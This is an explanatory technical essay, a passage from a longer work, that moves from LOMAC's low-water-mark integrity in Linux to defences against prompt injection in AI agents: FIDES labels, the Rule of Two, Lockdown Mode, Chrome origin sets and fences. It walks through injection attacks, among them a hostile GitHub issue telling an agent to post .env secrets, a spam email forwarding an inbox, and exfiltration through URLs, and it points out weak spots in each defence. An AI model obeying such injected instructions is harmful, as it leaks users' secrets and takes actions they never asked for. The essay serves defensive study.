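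These exceptions became a point of dispute when IBM programmers proposed SLIM, another low-water mark module for Linux. Stephen Smalley of the US National Security Agency argued in 2006 that when a program's job conflicts with the policy, such a system must either break the program or trust it to violate the policy, "at which point you are only pretending to enforce the model". Smalley preferred SELinux, which lets administrators write rules to fit each program's needs.

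With LOMAC, an attacker has to find a flaw in one of a few named trusted programs instead of in any program that runs as root. But two of them, `sshd` and `pump`, take input from the network, so attackers can reach them fairly easily. Fraser acknowledged that LOMAC would not stop a compromised trusted process from damaging the high-integrity part of the system. Fraser also conceded that the low-water mark compares "very poorly" with type enforcement, the method SELinux uses, at limiting each program to the privileges it needs.

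### Speed and gaps in protection

Fraser measured how much LOMAC slowed various tasks:

| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Building the Linux kernel | 3.1% |
| Serving web pages (data per second) | 0.3% |
| Starting programs | 16.4% |
| Switching between two processes that share a pipe | 16.4% |
| Copying a file 256 bytes at a time | 9.5% |
| Copying a file 4,096 bytes at a time | 2.8% |

The kernel build took about 278 seconds with LOMAC instead of 270, which few users would notice. The difference for the web server was smaller than the normal variation between runs. LOMAC slows copying less when the blocks are larger, probably because it checks each read and write, and larger blocks require fewer reads and writes. Starting a program is slow partly because LOMAC searches its list of rules from the top each time, even for files it has looked up before. Fraser had not yet tried to make the code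 fast.

The evidence on usability is weaker and includes no formal study. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on the chief scientist's workstation and forgot to mention it. The chief scientist, an experienced Linux user, didn't notice for 11 days, though the workstation was used only lightly during that time.

The 2001 version had several gaps:

- A process could *map* a file into its memory and then change it there without making a system call, which bypassed LOMAC. LOMAC also did not control memory that processes share.
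- Every file in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files, was low. Programs that depend on temporary files, such as the compiler `gcc`, could not run at the high level.
- Low processes had no protection from one another. A compromised web server could not alter system programs, but it could destroy users' files or shut down other servers.

An earlier version of LOMAC had a third, middle level that protected some users' files from programs exposed to the outside network. People had to open middle-level and low-level files in separate copies of their text editor and remember which was which. Fraser left this level out of the 2001 version because LOMAC was supposed to be nearly invisible.

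### Self-revocation

The worst compatibility problem appeared when Fraser typed an ordinary command into an early prototype:

```sh
ps auxw | less
```

`ps` lists the running processes, and `less` displays text one screen at a time. The vertical bar creates a *pipe*, a channel that carries the output of `ps` to `less`. Both programs and the pipe started at high. To make its list, `ps` read files in `/proc`, where the kernel publishes information about processes. Some of those files were low, so LOMAC demoted `ps`. LOMAC then blocked `ps` from writing to the high pipe, and `less` had nothing to display.

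Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, call it *self-revocation* when a process reads untrusted data, its level drops, and it loses the right to use files or channels that it already has open. They observe that most programs cope well if the system refuses to open a file, but are unprepared for a refusal when they later read or write. LOMAC compares levels at every read and write, but Linux normally checks a program's permission to use a file only when the program opens it, so programmers had little reason to plan for losing permission later.

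Self-revocation can also damage files. Suppose a high program is replacing a system file with a new 1,000-line version. After writing 600 lines, it reads a list from a user's home directory and drops to low. LOMAC blocks the remaining 400 lines, leaving the file incomplete. Catching the error does not help much, because the program is no longer allowed to finish the file or restore the old version.

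### Remedies for self-revocation

#### Process groups

Fraser's first remedy was to treat all processes in a *process group* as one. A shell normally puts the programs in a command like `ps auxw | less` into the same group. When `ps` reads a low file, LOMAC demotes `less` at the same moment and ignores the level of the pipe between them. The process list appears on the screen without any high process receiving low data.

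This worked for commands typed into a shell but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs, which use pipes differently. Fraser then tried giving pipes levels again, while still demoting any process that read low data from one. Neither approach helps the program that is halfway through writing a system file, because a demoted group still can't write to a high file.

#### Refusing the read

*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, describes a Linux module that denies access earlier than LOMAC does. The module tracks which processes and files are connected. If opening a low-integrity file would make a process lose access it already has, the module refuses to open the file and leaves the process's integrity level unchanged.

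In the earlier example, the program would get an error when it tried to open the user's list. It could skip the list and write the remaining 400 lines, or at least stop in an orderly way. A process that would not be harmed by a demotion may still read the low file and drop. The module thus applies the low-water mark when a demotion is harmless and strict integrity otherwise. It also handles *sockets*, another kind of channel between programs, because it follows the actual flow of data and does not rely on process groups. Sze and colleagues report a slowdown of a few percent.

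The disadvantage is that some programs can't read files that LOMAC would have let them read. A program that has finished writing to a high file but hasn't closed it would presumably be refused too, although demotion wouldn't harm it.

SLIM's developers had adopted much the same rule several years earlier. In January 2007, Mimi Zohar of IBM explained that if SLIM could not safely take away a process's existing access, it denied the read that would have demoted the process. Zohar admitted that users might find this annoying but said it had happened in only a few cases during testing.

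#### Levels that a process can regain

FreeBSD's version of LOMAC lets some processes raise their integrity grade again. According to the module's manual, *mac_lomac* (2002), each process has a current grade and a range, and may change its grade to any value within that range. Grades run from 0 to 65,535, with higher grades meaning more integrity.

A program file can also carry an *auxiliary label*. A process that runs the file takes the grade on that label if the grade is within the process's range. Suppose a process at grade 20, with a range of 5 to 20, runs a grade 20 program whose auxiliary label is 5. The process drops to 5 but keeps its range, so it can return to 20 later.

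A process that has moved from grade 20 to grade 5 can return to 20 only if it reads nothing below grade 5 in the meantime. According to the manual source in DragonFly BSD's *mac lomac.4*, a process is demoted only if its current grade is higher than the grade of the data it reads. If it reads grade 3 data, its current grade and both ends of its range fall to 3, and it can't rise again. If it reads grade 5 data, it isn't demoted. Under the manual's rules, it could then return to 20 and write what it had read to a grade 20 file.

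Setting an auxiliary label is therefore a form of endorsement, because whoever sets it trusts the program to handle lower-grade data safely. The label helps programs that need to work at a low level for a while, but it doesn't undo a real demotion, so an unprepared program can still lose access to its open files. The FreeBSD module does address one of LOMAC's earlier gaps, since it can revoke a demoted process's access to files it has mapped into memory.

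### Why the design stayed uncommon

Microsoft considered the low-water mark for Windows but decided against it. A process might open many high-integrity files and then drop to low integrity after reading a single low-integrity one. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that closing all those files would significantly affect how the program behaves. Leaving them open would be risky, because other low-integrity processes could tamper with the demoted process and change the high-integrity files through it. Microsoft knew of Fraser's work, which is on the reading list in its *Windows Integrity Mechanism Resources*.

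Windows Vista instead took the minimum only once, when a process starts. In an example from Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, a medium-level command window runs `lowcalc.exe`, a program file with a low label, and the new process starts at low. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode also ran at low from the start. Reading untrusted data later does not lower a process's level, so a medium-level program that opens a malicious document stays at medium, which is the case LOMAC was built to catch. By default, a process can read files at any level but cannot write to anything above its own. This is close to another policy in Biba's report, the *ring policy*, which stops direct tampering and relies on each program to check what it reads.

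In Linux, the difficulty of taking away access to open files was a major argument against SLIM. *SLIM main patch* (Hall, 2006), posted in August, withdrew a demoted process's permission to write to higher files, including those it had mapped into memory. Three weeks later, *Integrity Service and SLIM* (Hall, 2006) removed the part that dealt with open files because it had "too many corner cases". Arjan van de Ven, another kernel developer, raised one such case, in which a file might already be on its way to the process through a socket when the process was demoted.

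Hellwig (2007), in *mprotect abuse in slim*, asked for SLIM to be dropped because of how it altered open files and mapped memory, and because it served no "real-life purpose". In a later message that Serge Hallyn quotes, Hellwig added that withdrawing access is "not trivial, otherwise we'd have it", and that any such feature belonged in the core kernel.

SLIM's developers had also faced the concern that every process would eventually sink to the lowest level, but they reported that in normal use the system settled into a roughly equal mix of its three levels. Web browsers and email programs dropped immediately, as intended. The printing software and IBM's Notes handled demotion badly because it happened well into start-up, so the developers made both start at the lowest level. Shells tended to sink over time, but users could open new ones.

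Sze and colleagues argue more broadly that mainstream systems have avoided strict control of information flow because it limits what people can do with their computers. Fraser had blamed the poor uptake of earlier systems on the burden of using them, and designed LOMAC to reduce that burden. FreeBSD adopted LOMAC, but only as a module that administrators had to choose to load.

This is conjecture, but LOMAC may also have protected the wrong things for many people. An administrator can reinstall system programs from a disk, but users' documents are harder to replace. LOMAC left most of those documents at the low level, where a compromised browser could still change them.

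## FIDES: a trust label on an agent's whole context

LOMAC let a process read anything, then took away its power to change important files. FIDES does much the same to AI agents. It keeps one label for everything the agent's model has read in a session, and code outside the model checks that label before each tool runs. Costa and colleagues designed it at Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced a version for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

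FIDES stands for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. "Deterministic" means the same labels always produce the same decision, unlike a model's learned resistance to injected instructions.

### How the label changes and what it blocks

Each label pairs an integrity value, T (trusted) or U (untrusted), with a confidentiality value, L (public) or H (secret). A session normally starts at (T, L), because Costa and colleagues assume that the user's request and the developer's instructions are trusted and public.

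The program that runs the agent joins the label of each new message to the conversation's label. An untrusted public web page changes the conversation's label from (T, L) to (U, L). A confidential company record then changes it to (U, H), the most restrictive of the four possible labels. The label stays there for the rest of the session.

Every response from the model inherits the conversation's label. If the response requests a tool, the label applies to the choice of tool and to each argument, such as the recipient of an email. Before running a tool that could do harm, the program checks this condition:

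ℓ_tool ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, any)

Here ℓ_tool is the label on the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments. If any of these labels is U, the program refuses the call. A second check, for confidentiality, requires everyone who would receive the data to be on the data's list of permitted readers. If the tool runs, its result gets the combined label of the call and any data the tool read.

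For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, which rules out direct flows of secret data into public places. An outsider could still infer something about the secret data from the agent's choice of tools. They accept this gap because closing it would block too many useful actions.

In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks and prompt injections, FIDES stopped every attack when it had appropriate policies. With the policy checks off, practical attacks got through every design tested, including FIDES, so tracking labels gives no protection without the checks.

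### A hostile bug report, step by step

Microsoft illustrates the released version with an agent that sorts *issues*, the bug reports and requests that people post to a GitHub project. The agent has four tools: `read_issue`, `read_file`, `post_comment` and `write_file`.

An attacker posts an issue that begins with an ordinary complaint about a failed build on a Mac. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a fake system message saying that the user has authorised access to the project's secrets. The message instructs the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and post its contents as a public comment.

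The developer has declared a limit on each of the two tools that change something. `write_file` does not accept an untrusted context, and `post_comment` does not accept a context above "public". Suppose the model falls for the trick completely:

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for help with the issue | trusted, public | trusted, public | The session begins |
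| The agent calls `read_issue` | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | FIDES allows the call |
| The agent calls `read_file(".env")` | trusted, private | untrusted, private | FIDES allows the call |
| The agent calls `post_comment` with the secrets | none | untrusted, private | FIDES refuses, because the context is private |
| The agent calls `write_file` instead | none | untrusted, private | FIDES refuses, because the context is untrusted |

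The two marks arrive separately, so the agent loses `write_file` as soon as it reads the issue but loses `post_comment` only after it reads the private file. The labels don't depend on whether the model noticed the attack or ignored the hostile paragraph.

By default, a refused tool call returns an error. In this example, the developer has chosen to ask the user for approval instead, and the request names the tool and the label that caused the problem. The example also lets the main model read the issue directly, although the default setting hides untrusted text from it.

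#### Ways around the two limits

An attacker might still do harm with a comment that contains no secrets. The context is still public after the second step, so `post_comment`'s limit would not stop the agent from posting a link to a fake bug fix. According to Microsoft's introduction to the example, FIDES blocks `post_comment` whenever untrusted content is in the context, but the tool's declaration sets only a confidentiality limit. A developer could add the integrity limit, but the agent would then need approval to answer any public issue, and answering public issues is a large part of its job.

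The configuration is also unclear about `read_file`. The example lists only `read_issue` as a tool that may run in an untrusted context, yet the walkthrough lets `read_file` run after the hostile issue has arrived. Anyone adopting the feature should test how it handles unlisted tools.

Data can also leak through the agent's final answer, the route EchoLeak used. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, though their design can check them as well. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, which would bring them under the same confidentiality rule as `post_comment`.

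### Why checking the arguments is not enough

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers, and someone emails it "invoice overdue". The agent looks up the supplier's account number and the amount in the company's own records, then calls the payment tool. Both arguments come from trusted data, so a check limited to the arguments would allow the payment, even though the agent would not have paid that day without the email.

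This is an implicit flow, like the web form that made a Perl program delete a file whose name was a constant. FIDES catches it by labelling the whole context. The email makes the context untrusted, the payment call inherits that label, and FIDES blocks the call.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, needed two separate theorems for the same reason. The first, Action Integrity, guarantees that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is something the user typed or approved for that tool. Approvals can be reused and are not tied to a task or a date, so this theorem alone would allow the payment if the user had approved the account number and the amount last month.

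Their second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, covers the decision to act. It compares two runs with the same starting state and user input that differ only in their untrusted text. If the approval screens showed the same things in both runs, the agent must have taken the same actions. An email could therefore trigger a payment only by changing something on a screen that the user, or a model acting as verifier, could inspect.

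FIDES cannot tell a false reminder from a genuine one, and most reminders are probably genuine. Although it correctly tracks what influenced the agent, it often blocks payments that should go ahead, so in practice someone has to approve them.

#### Which check the framework makes

Microsoft's post describes the check in both ways. One passage describes a check on the arguments, in which the framework blocks `write_file` if the path or the text to be written came from an untrusted source. A few lines later, the check is against the combined label of everything the model has read in the run.

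Microsoft's documentation for the released module consistently gives the second version, in which a tool that does not accept untrusted input cannot run once the context is untrusted. The walkthrough fits this reading. FIDES blocks the comment without checking its wording, because the context is private.

The two checks usually give the same answer, because any argument the model writes inherits the context's label. They can differ when the program fills in an argument with stored text that the model has never read. The context may then be trusted while that argument is not, and checking only the context would miss this. The original paper's condition covers both, because it combines the decision's label with the label on every argument.

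### Labels for GitHub data

A context label can only be as accurate as the labels on the data that enters the context. Many agents get their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results from GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to issues and code. Developers request these labels with the setting `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`.

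The work responds to an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year earlier. The attacker opened an issue in a public *repository*, the store for a project's files and history, and asked for information from a private one. An agent with access to both could read the private data and post it publicly.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, now has experimental support for these labels, turned on by a switch called `FIDES_IFC`. It updates its context label after every tool result and attaches that label to each tool call. So far the feature enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and does not support other MCP servers.

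GitHub's system for running agents in automated workflows also tracks labels. According to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev, it records the secrecy and integrity tags that each agent has accumulated. Besides "allow" and "deny", it can permit access but require the labels to propagate, which is close to LOMAC's rule for reading a low file.

#### When private data may leave

Microsoft describes a policy against the GitHub attack that stops an agent from posting publicly if its context is both untrusted and private. This is looser than the limit on `post_comment` in the earlier example, which applied to any private context. The reasoning, known as *robust declassification*, is that nobody can have tricked an agent that has read nothing untrusted, so if it releases private data, the user probably wanted it to.

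That assumption leaves out the model's own mistakes. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to reply to unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked a question. No one is attacking, but the agent might include the sales figures in its reply to Marco. A rule based on permitted readers would block that reply unless it was approved, because only Alex may read both emails. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could send it without approval. The reader rule is better where accidental leaks matter as much as attacks, but it requires an accurate list of readers for every document.

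#### Who counts as trusted

pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for a May 2026 version of the server's label code, gives these rules:

| Data | Public repository | Private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Files | untrusted, public | trusted, private |
| Issues | untrusted, public | untrusted, private |

Files in a public repository are untrusted because anyone can propose a change that ends up in them. In a private one, only invited collaborators can make changes. Issues are always untrusted in this version because an attacker may control their text.

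Microsoft instead describes both files and issues from private repositories as trusted. Under the policy above, an agent that has read only private issues may post publicly if those issues are trusted, but not if they are untrusted, because its context is then both untrusted and private. Treating private issues as untrusted seems safer, since an employee could easily paste a customer's email into one. GitHub may have since changed its rule, because later versions of the code no longer include this package.

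The code also treats an empty search result as public, on the grounds that it reveals no repository data. This is a small example of the gap in explicit secrecy. An agent that searches a company's private projects for a customer's name and finds nothing has still learned something about those projects, but its label doesn't reflect that.

### Tools without labels

Developers will sometimes forget to label a tool. At release, an unlabelled tool counted as trusted and public, which Microsoft listed as a limitation. In its post, Microsoft asked users whether untrusted would be a better default.

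The Microsoft documentation has the stricter default, which treats tool output without a label as untrusted and public. According to the documentation, a tool that someone forgot to label therefore "fails closed rather than open". A separate rule treats other unlabelled content as trusted, on the assumption that it comes from the developer.

That is true only for integrity. Suppose the developer of the issue-sorting agent forgets to label `read_file`. The contents of `.env` then enter the context as untrusted and *public*, so the context stays public and the confidentiality limit on `post_comment` lets the passwords through. The developer can change the default to private, but then the agent couldn't post publicly after using any unlabelled tool, even a weather tool.

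Microsoft suggests guessing labels from information that some MCP tools already supply. Results from a tool that reaches the open internet would be labeled untrusted, and results from a tool that requires a login would be labeled private. This would probably label `.env` private when it is read from a remote server that requires a login, but not when a local tool reads it without one.

A developer can also run FIDES without enforcement, so that it tracks labels but blocks nothing. Microsoft recommends watching the log in this mode to see which calls FIDES would have blocked. Until the developer trusts the labels enough to enforce a policy, they only provide information, as Linux taint flags mostly do.

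### The rest of the run

Microsoft warns that once an issue enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the issue. Agents thus have a form of LOMAC's self-revocation problem. If an agent has edited three of five files and then opens an issue to check a detail, it can't edit the other two without approval.

Starting a new session for each issue helps with only part of this. Suppose an agent handles 40 issues in one run, 10 of which report real typos it should correct. If the first issue is hostile, its text could influence all 10 corrections. With separate sessions, that text could affect only its own session. But FIDES would require approval 10 times either way, and no improvement in tracking would change that, because untrusted text did cause each correction.

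The full version of FIDES can avoid other refusals by hiding untrusted text from the main model, so that the context label stays clean. Costa and colleagues found that, with policies enforced, this version completed on average 8% more AgentDojo tasks than the basic design with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, another OpenAI model of the period.

Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire people into approving without thinking, which attackers can exploit. Microsoft calls the current requests coarse because they show which tool and label caused the problem but not how the labels combined. A user who reads that `write_file` was called in an untrusted context may not know whether the cause was the issue now on the screen or one from an hour ago. Microsoft proposes dialogs that show where the untrusted data came from or who would newly gain access to private data.

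### Letting labels decay

An agent on a long task can run out of room in its context. Many agent programs then *compact* the conversation by replacing older messages with a short summary. Microsoft is considering "compaction-aware label decay", which would relax the context's label at this point, but the announcement doesn't explain how.

A summary can repeat an attacker's false claim in the agent's own words after the original text is gone. In the GitHub example, the model might summarise the hostile issue as "Build fails on Mac; the user has authorised access to secrets". If compaction also made the context trusted again, the agent could use `write_file` while still believing that claim. Resetting a canvas can safely clear its mark because the reset erases every pixel, but a summary keeps some of the original content.

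Decay is safe only if the new context contains nothing that the untrusted text influenced. The program would have to remove the issue, everything the model wrote after reading it, and the result of every tool call the model then made. It could keep the earlier messages, or have a model summarise only those messages in a fresh context.

In the walkthrough, the contents of `.env` are labeled trusted because the attacker did not write the file, even though the attacker chose which file the agent read. If the program deleted only the messages labeled untrusted and recalculated the context's label from the rest, the file's contents would stay and the context would become trusted again. An attacker could use this to select, say, an outdated set of instructions from a project's trusted files. The original paper's rule avoids this problem because a tool's result inherits the label of the decision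 to call the tool. The choice between these labeling methods doesn't affect the integrity check while the context stays untrusted, but it would matter a great deal with decay.

The attacker must also have no influence over the choice of what to keep. A model that has read the issue shouldn't make that choice, since the issue could contain instructions about which messages to delete. A fixed rule, such as returning to the last point where the context was trusted, would avoid this. Files and notes that the agent saved after that point would need to keep their own labels, or the untrusted text could return through them.

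A more ambitious approach measures which messages affected the model's output and drops the labels of the others. Costa and colleagues describe research that identifies the influential messages and then generates the response again from those alone. This is sounder than relabelling the first response because the context for the second response excludes the other messages, although they may have affected which messages were selected.

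*Sightline* (2026), a study of how data flows through calls to language models, explains why measuring influence is unreliable. A model gives every part of its input some attention, and even a part that gets very little can decide the output. Testing whether the answer changes when a message is removed can also mislead. If two emails contain the same false claim, removing either one may change nothing, so both look harmless. *Sightline* concludes that a method that discards possible influences is dependable only if its users know how often it misses one. With a known error rate, decay could be a reasonable risk for correcting typos, but it would not provide the deterministic guarantee FIDES was built to give.

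Agent Framework's Python release of 13 November 2026 is stricter about incomplete histories. It ties FIDES's policy state to the exact conversation history, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026). If part of that history has changed or is missing because of partial archiving, the framework stops before querying the model or carrying out an approved action. Safe decay would also need an exact history, because a program can recalculate a label only for messages it can account for.

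## Limits set per session: the Rule of Two, Lockdown Mode and Chrome's origin sets

FIDES has to label every message correctly and keep the agent's label up to date as the agent works. A developer can avoid this by deciding before a session starts which powers the agent will have. These limits don't depend on labels because they apply whether or not the agent reads anything hostile.

### The Rule of Two

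Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks developers to check an agent for three properties:

- A: it reads input that an attacker might have written.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can communicate with the outside world or change state, for example by editing a file or making a booking.

An agent should have at most two of these within one session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or they have to be checked in some other reliable way.

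Meta took the name "Rule of Two" from a 2019 Chromium guideline. Under that guideline, as Willison (2025) describes it, programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges. Meta also drew on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal the data from a system that combines all three.

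Meta's main example is an assistant called Email-Bot. A spam email contains hidden instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the theft:

| Property removed | Limit on Email-Bot | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads email only from trusted senders | The spam never enters its context |
| B | It has no access to sensitive data or systems | It has nothing worth stealing |
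| C | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The stolen text can't reach the attacker |

Only the third version is much use for managing an inbox, since the first ignores most of the email and the second can't see it. Narrowing a property can also count as removing it. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details, but it asks before booking anything. It also opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself, because an address can carry stolen data, as in EchoLeak.

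A fresh context window resets the rule's limits, but Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session, in one direction. This one-way change is the part of the rule closest to LOMAC. An agent might browse the internet with properties A and C, then give up communication when it turns to internal systems, which leaves it with A and B. It has to lose communication before it opens the first private file, and it can't regain it while the context holds both a stranger's text and company data. The agent also has to lose the ability to change those internal systems, or it would still have all three properties.

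#### Harm without private data

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for covering changes of state, which the trifecta leaves out. He then noticed that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads rival shops' websites and updates the prices in an online store has no private data, because the prices are public, but a hidden instruction on a rival's page could make it set every price to one cent.

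Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely only where nothing important to its user is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. On that reading, the store's price list is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. Meta changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

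The rule still holds under Ayzenberg's answer, but B becomes harder to judge. A developer has to ask whether anything the agent can alter would matter if it went wrong, and for most useful agents the answer is yes. The rule is then stricter than "choose two of three" sounds. It comes close to forbidding any agent that reads untrusted text from making an important change, or sending out private data, without supervision.

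Willison still considered it the best practical advice available, partly because of *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. *Spotlighting*, one of these defences, marks untrusted text so that the model will treat it as data. Fixed attacks beat spotlighting 28% of the time, and adaptive attacks beat it 99% of the time. A session that can't send data out doesn't depend on the model resisting such attacks.

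Supervision is the weak part of the rule. Users may approve requests without reading them, as they may with FIDES. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that run in the background with nobody there to approve their actions.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that mostly removes the communication half of property C. OpenAI announced it for several organisational plans on 13 February (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and began extending it to personal and small-business accounts on 4 June.

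OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes the setting's purpose as preventing the last stage of a data theft, when the data leaves. The setting therefore limits ChatGPT to reading copies of web pages stored by OpenAI, so a web address containing the user's data never reaches an attacker's server. It is not designed to keep injections out.

Lockdown Mode turns off deep research and agent mode. It restricts images from the web, which EchoLeak used to send data out. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

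Several things stay open:

- Users can still upload files, and a hidden instruction in one can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.
- ChatGPT's memory and the option to share a conversation work as before.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its network access.
- In workspaces that an organisation manages, connected apps keep working if an administrator has enabled them.

OpenAI advises administrators to judge an app's write actions by who can see the result. By this test, adding an entry to a private calendar would be fairly safe, while commenting on a public project could expose data to an attacker. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data, but it can supply the data that an attacker wants.

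Willison (2026) thought Lockdown Mode looked "really good". OpenAI does not promise that it stops every theft, and mentions enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks. The same February announcement introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features, but these only warn the user.

#### Turning it off for one chat

Users with personal accounts can suspend Lockdown Mode for a single chat and turn it back on later, but this can remove the protection when it is needed. Suppose a user has uploaded a confidential contract and ChatGPT has read a stored page with a hidden instruction. The user then wants today's exchange rate, finds that live browsing is off, and suspends the mode. ChatGPT can now reach the live web again, with the contract and the instruction presumably both still in its context. Looking up the rate in a separate chat would avoid this.

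Lockdown Mode is stricter in managed workspaces, where an administrator assigns it through a role. If a member has a second role that grants a blocked feature, the Lockdown role still blocks it. The more restrictive role takes precedence, as the more restrictive label does when two labels combine. To restore the feature, a workspace owner has to remove the member from the Lockdown role.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

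A browser agent needs access to the live web. The user may also be logged in to a bank and an email account in the same browser, so a hijacked agent could carry data from one site to another. The browser's usual separation of origins doesn't prevent this, because the agent can open both sites as the user.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's answer, Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome keeps one set of origins that the agent may only read and another on which it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable, while the user's bank would be in neither set. Chrome would also hide content embedded from origins outside both sets, such as an advertisement on the recipe page, so the model would not see any instructions in it.

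The sets can grow during the session. If the *planner*, the model that decides what to do next, tries to open a site outside them, a separate model first checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. Chrome adds the origin and opens the page only if the site passes this check. The same check applies when a page tries to send the browser to a new origin by itself. A fixed rule also lets the planner open an address it has composed only if that address is known and public, so that it can't hide private data in the address.

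Chrome enforces the sets with ordinary code, but which sites are added to them depends on a model's judgement. That model does not read web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. But the planner, which requests new sites, does read web content. A hidden instruction on the recipe page to open the bank's website would probably fail because banking has nothing to do with groceries. An instruction to buy the flour from the attacker's own shop might succeed, since a shop that sells flour looks relevant.

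An attack can also come from content on a site that the agent is already using. A fake review on the grocery shop's own page has the same origin as the shop and could cause the agent to add something the user didn't ask for to the basket. For such cases, Chrome also has a "User Alignment Critic", another model shielded from web content, which can veto any action that doesn't fit the user's goal. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to" pause for permission.

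Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still listed limiting the agent to relevant origins as a main defence, but did not mention separate sets for reading and writing.

Neither Lockdown Mode nor Chrome reduces an agent's powers because of what it has read. A Lockdown chat has the same restrictions before and after the agent reads a hostile page, and a Chrome agent can gain access to more sites after reading one. This means neither company has to label data, but ChatGPT users in Lockdown Mode lose live browsing even in chats with no untrusted content.

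### Fences

A *fence* revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an agent that can fetch web pages and is asked to look up a user's account number, then read and summarise an email. The email contains an instruction to fetch a URL on the attacker's site that includes the account number. With a fence, the monitor revokes the fetching tool as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to use the tool, but the monitor blocks the call. The user still gets the summary because the task doesn't require fetching web pages.

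The timing has to be right. Suppose the agent can send messages and has to read both an email and a secret:

| Order of steps | What a hostile email can do |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, raise the fence | Send the secret before the fence goes up |
| Read the email, raise the fence, read the secret | Send private data that the agent already had in memory |
| Raise the fence, read the email, read the secret | Send nothing |

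Restoring an agent's tools too early is just as dangerous. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent handles one request after another and regains its sending tool with each new user message. The previous email is still in the context, so the agent can now follow that email's instructions and use the tool. Suspending Lockdown Mode halfway through a chat has the same flaw. A *session fence* returns the tools only when a new session has cleared the context.

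#### What a fence guarantees

Dongol's first paper covers leaks, and the second, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, extends the result to unwanted actions. It compares the real agent with an imaginary *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can make it do only what the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted content of the attacker's choice. The test also covers the order of events, so if an injection delays a payment until after the user has typed "cancel", the agent fails unless the reference agent could also have paid that late.

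By the theorem, a fence or session fence gives an agent relative integrity if it covers every tool an injection can call and no trusted input restores access to those tools. This holds for any plan, regardless of which texts the model mistakes for instructions or at which steps it obeys them. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. For agents that run forever, the theorem also requires that the model eventually stop obeying injections.

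The most important assumption is that a trusted planner fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model can summarise an email or answer a question about it, and the plan may branch on the answer, but the model can't add a step. Many agents don't work this way. In Microsoft's GitHub example for FIDES, the model reads an issue and then chooses the next tool. Dongol leaves such agents out because, without a fixed plan, there is no reference agent to compare them with. A fence may still help these agents, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

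The other assumptions are easier to meet, though a real product could break any of them:

- Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the monitor.
- An injected instruction makes one tool call at a time. If it could run a whole program and overwrite the agent's stored data, a planned step might send the wrong thing.
- The model doesn't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers.
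- An attacker can't write to the sources of trusted input. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, for example, is not a trusted source.
- A fresh session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content, including any memory.

#### The changed payee

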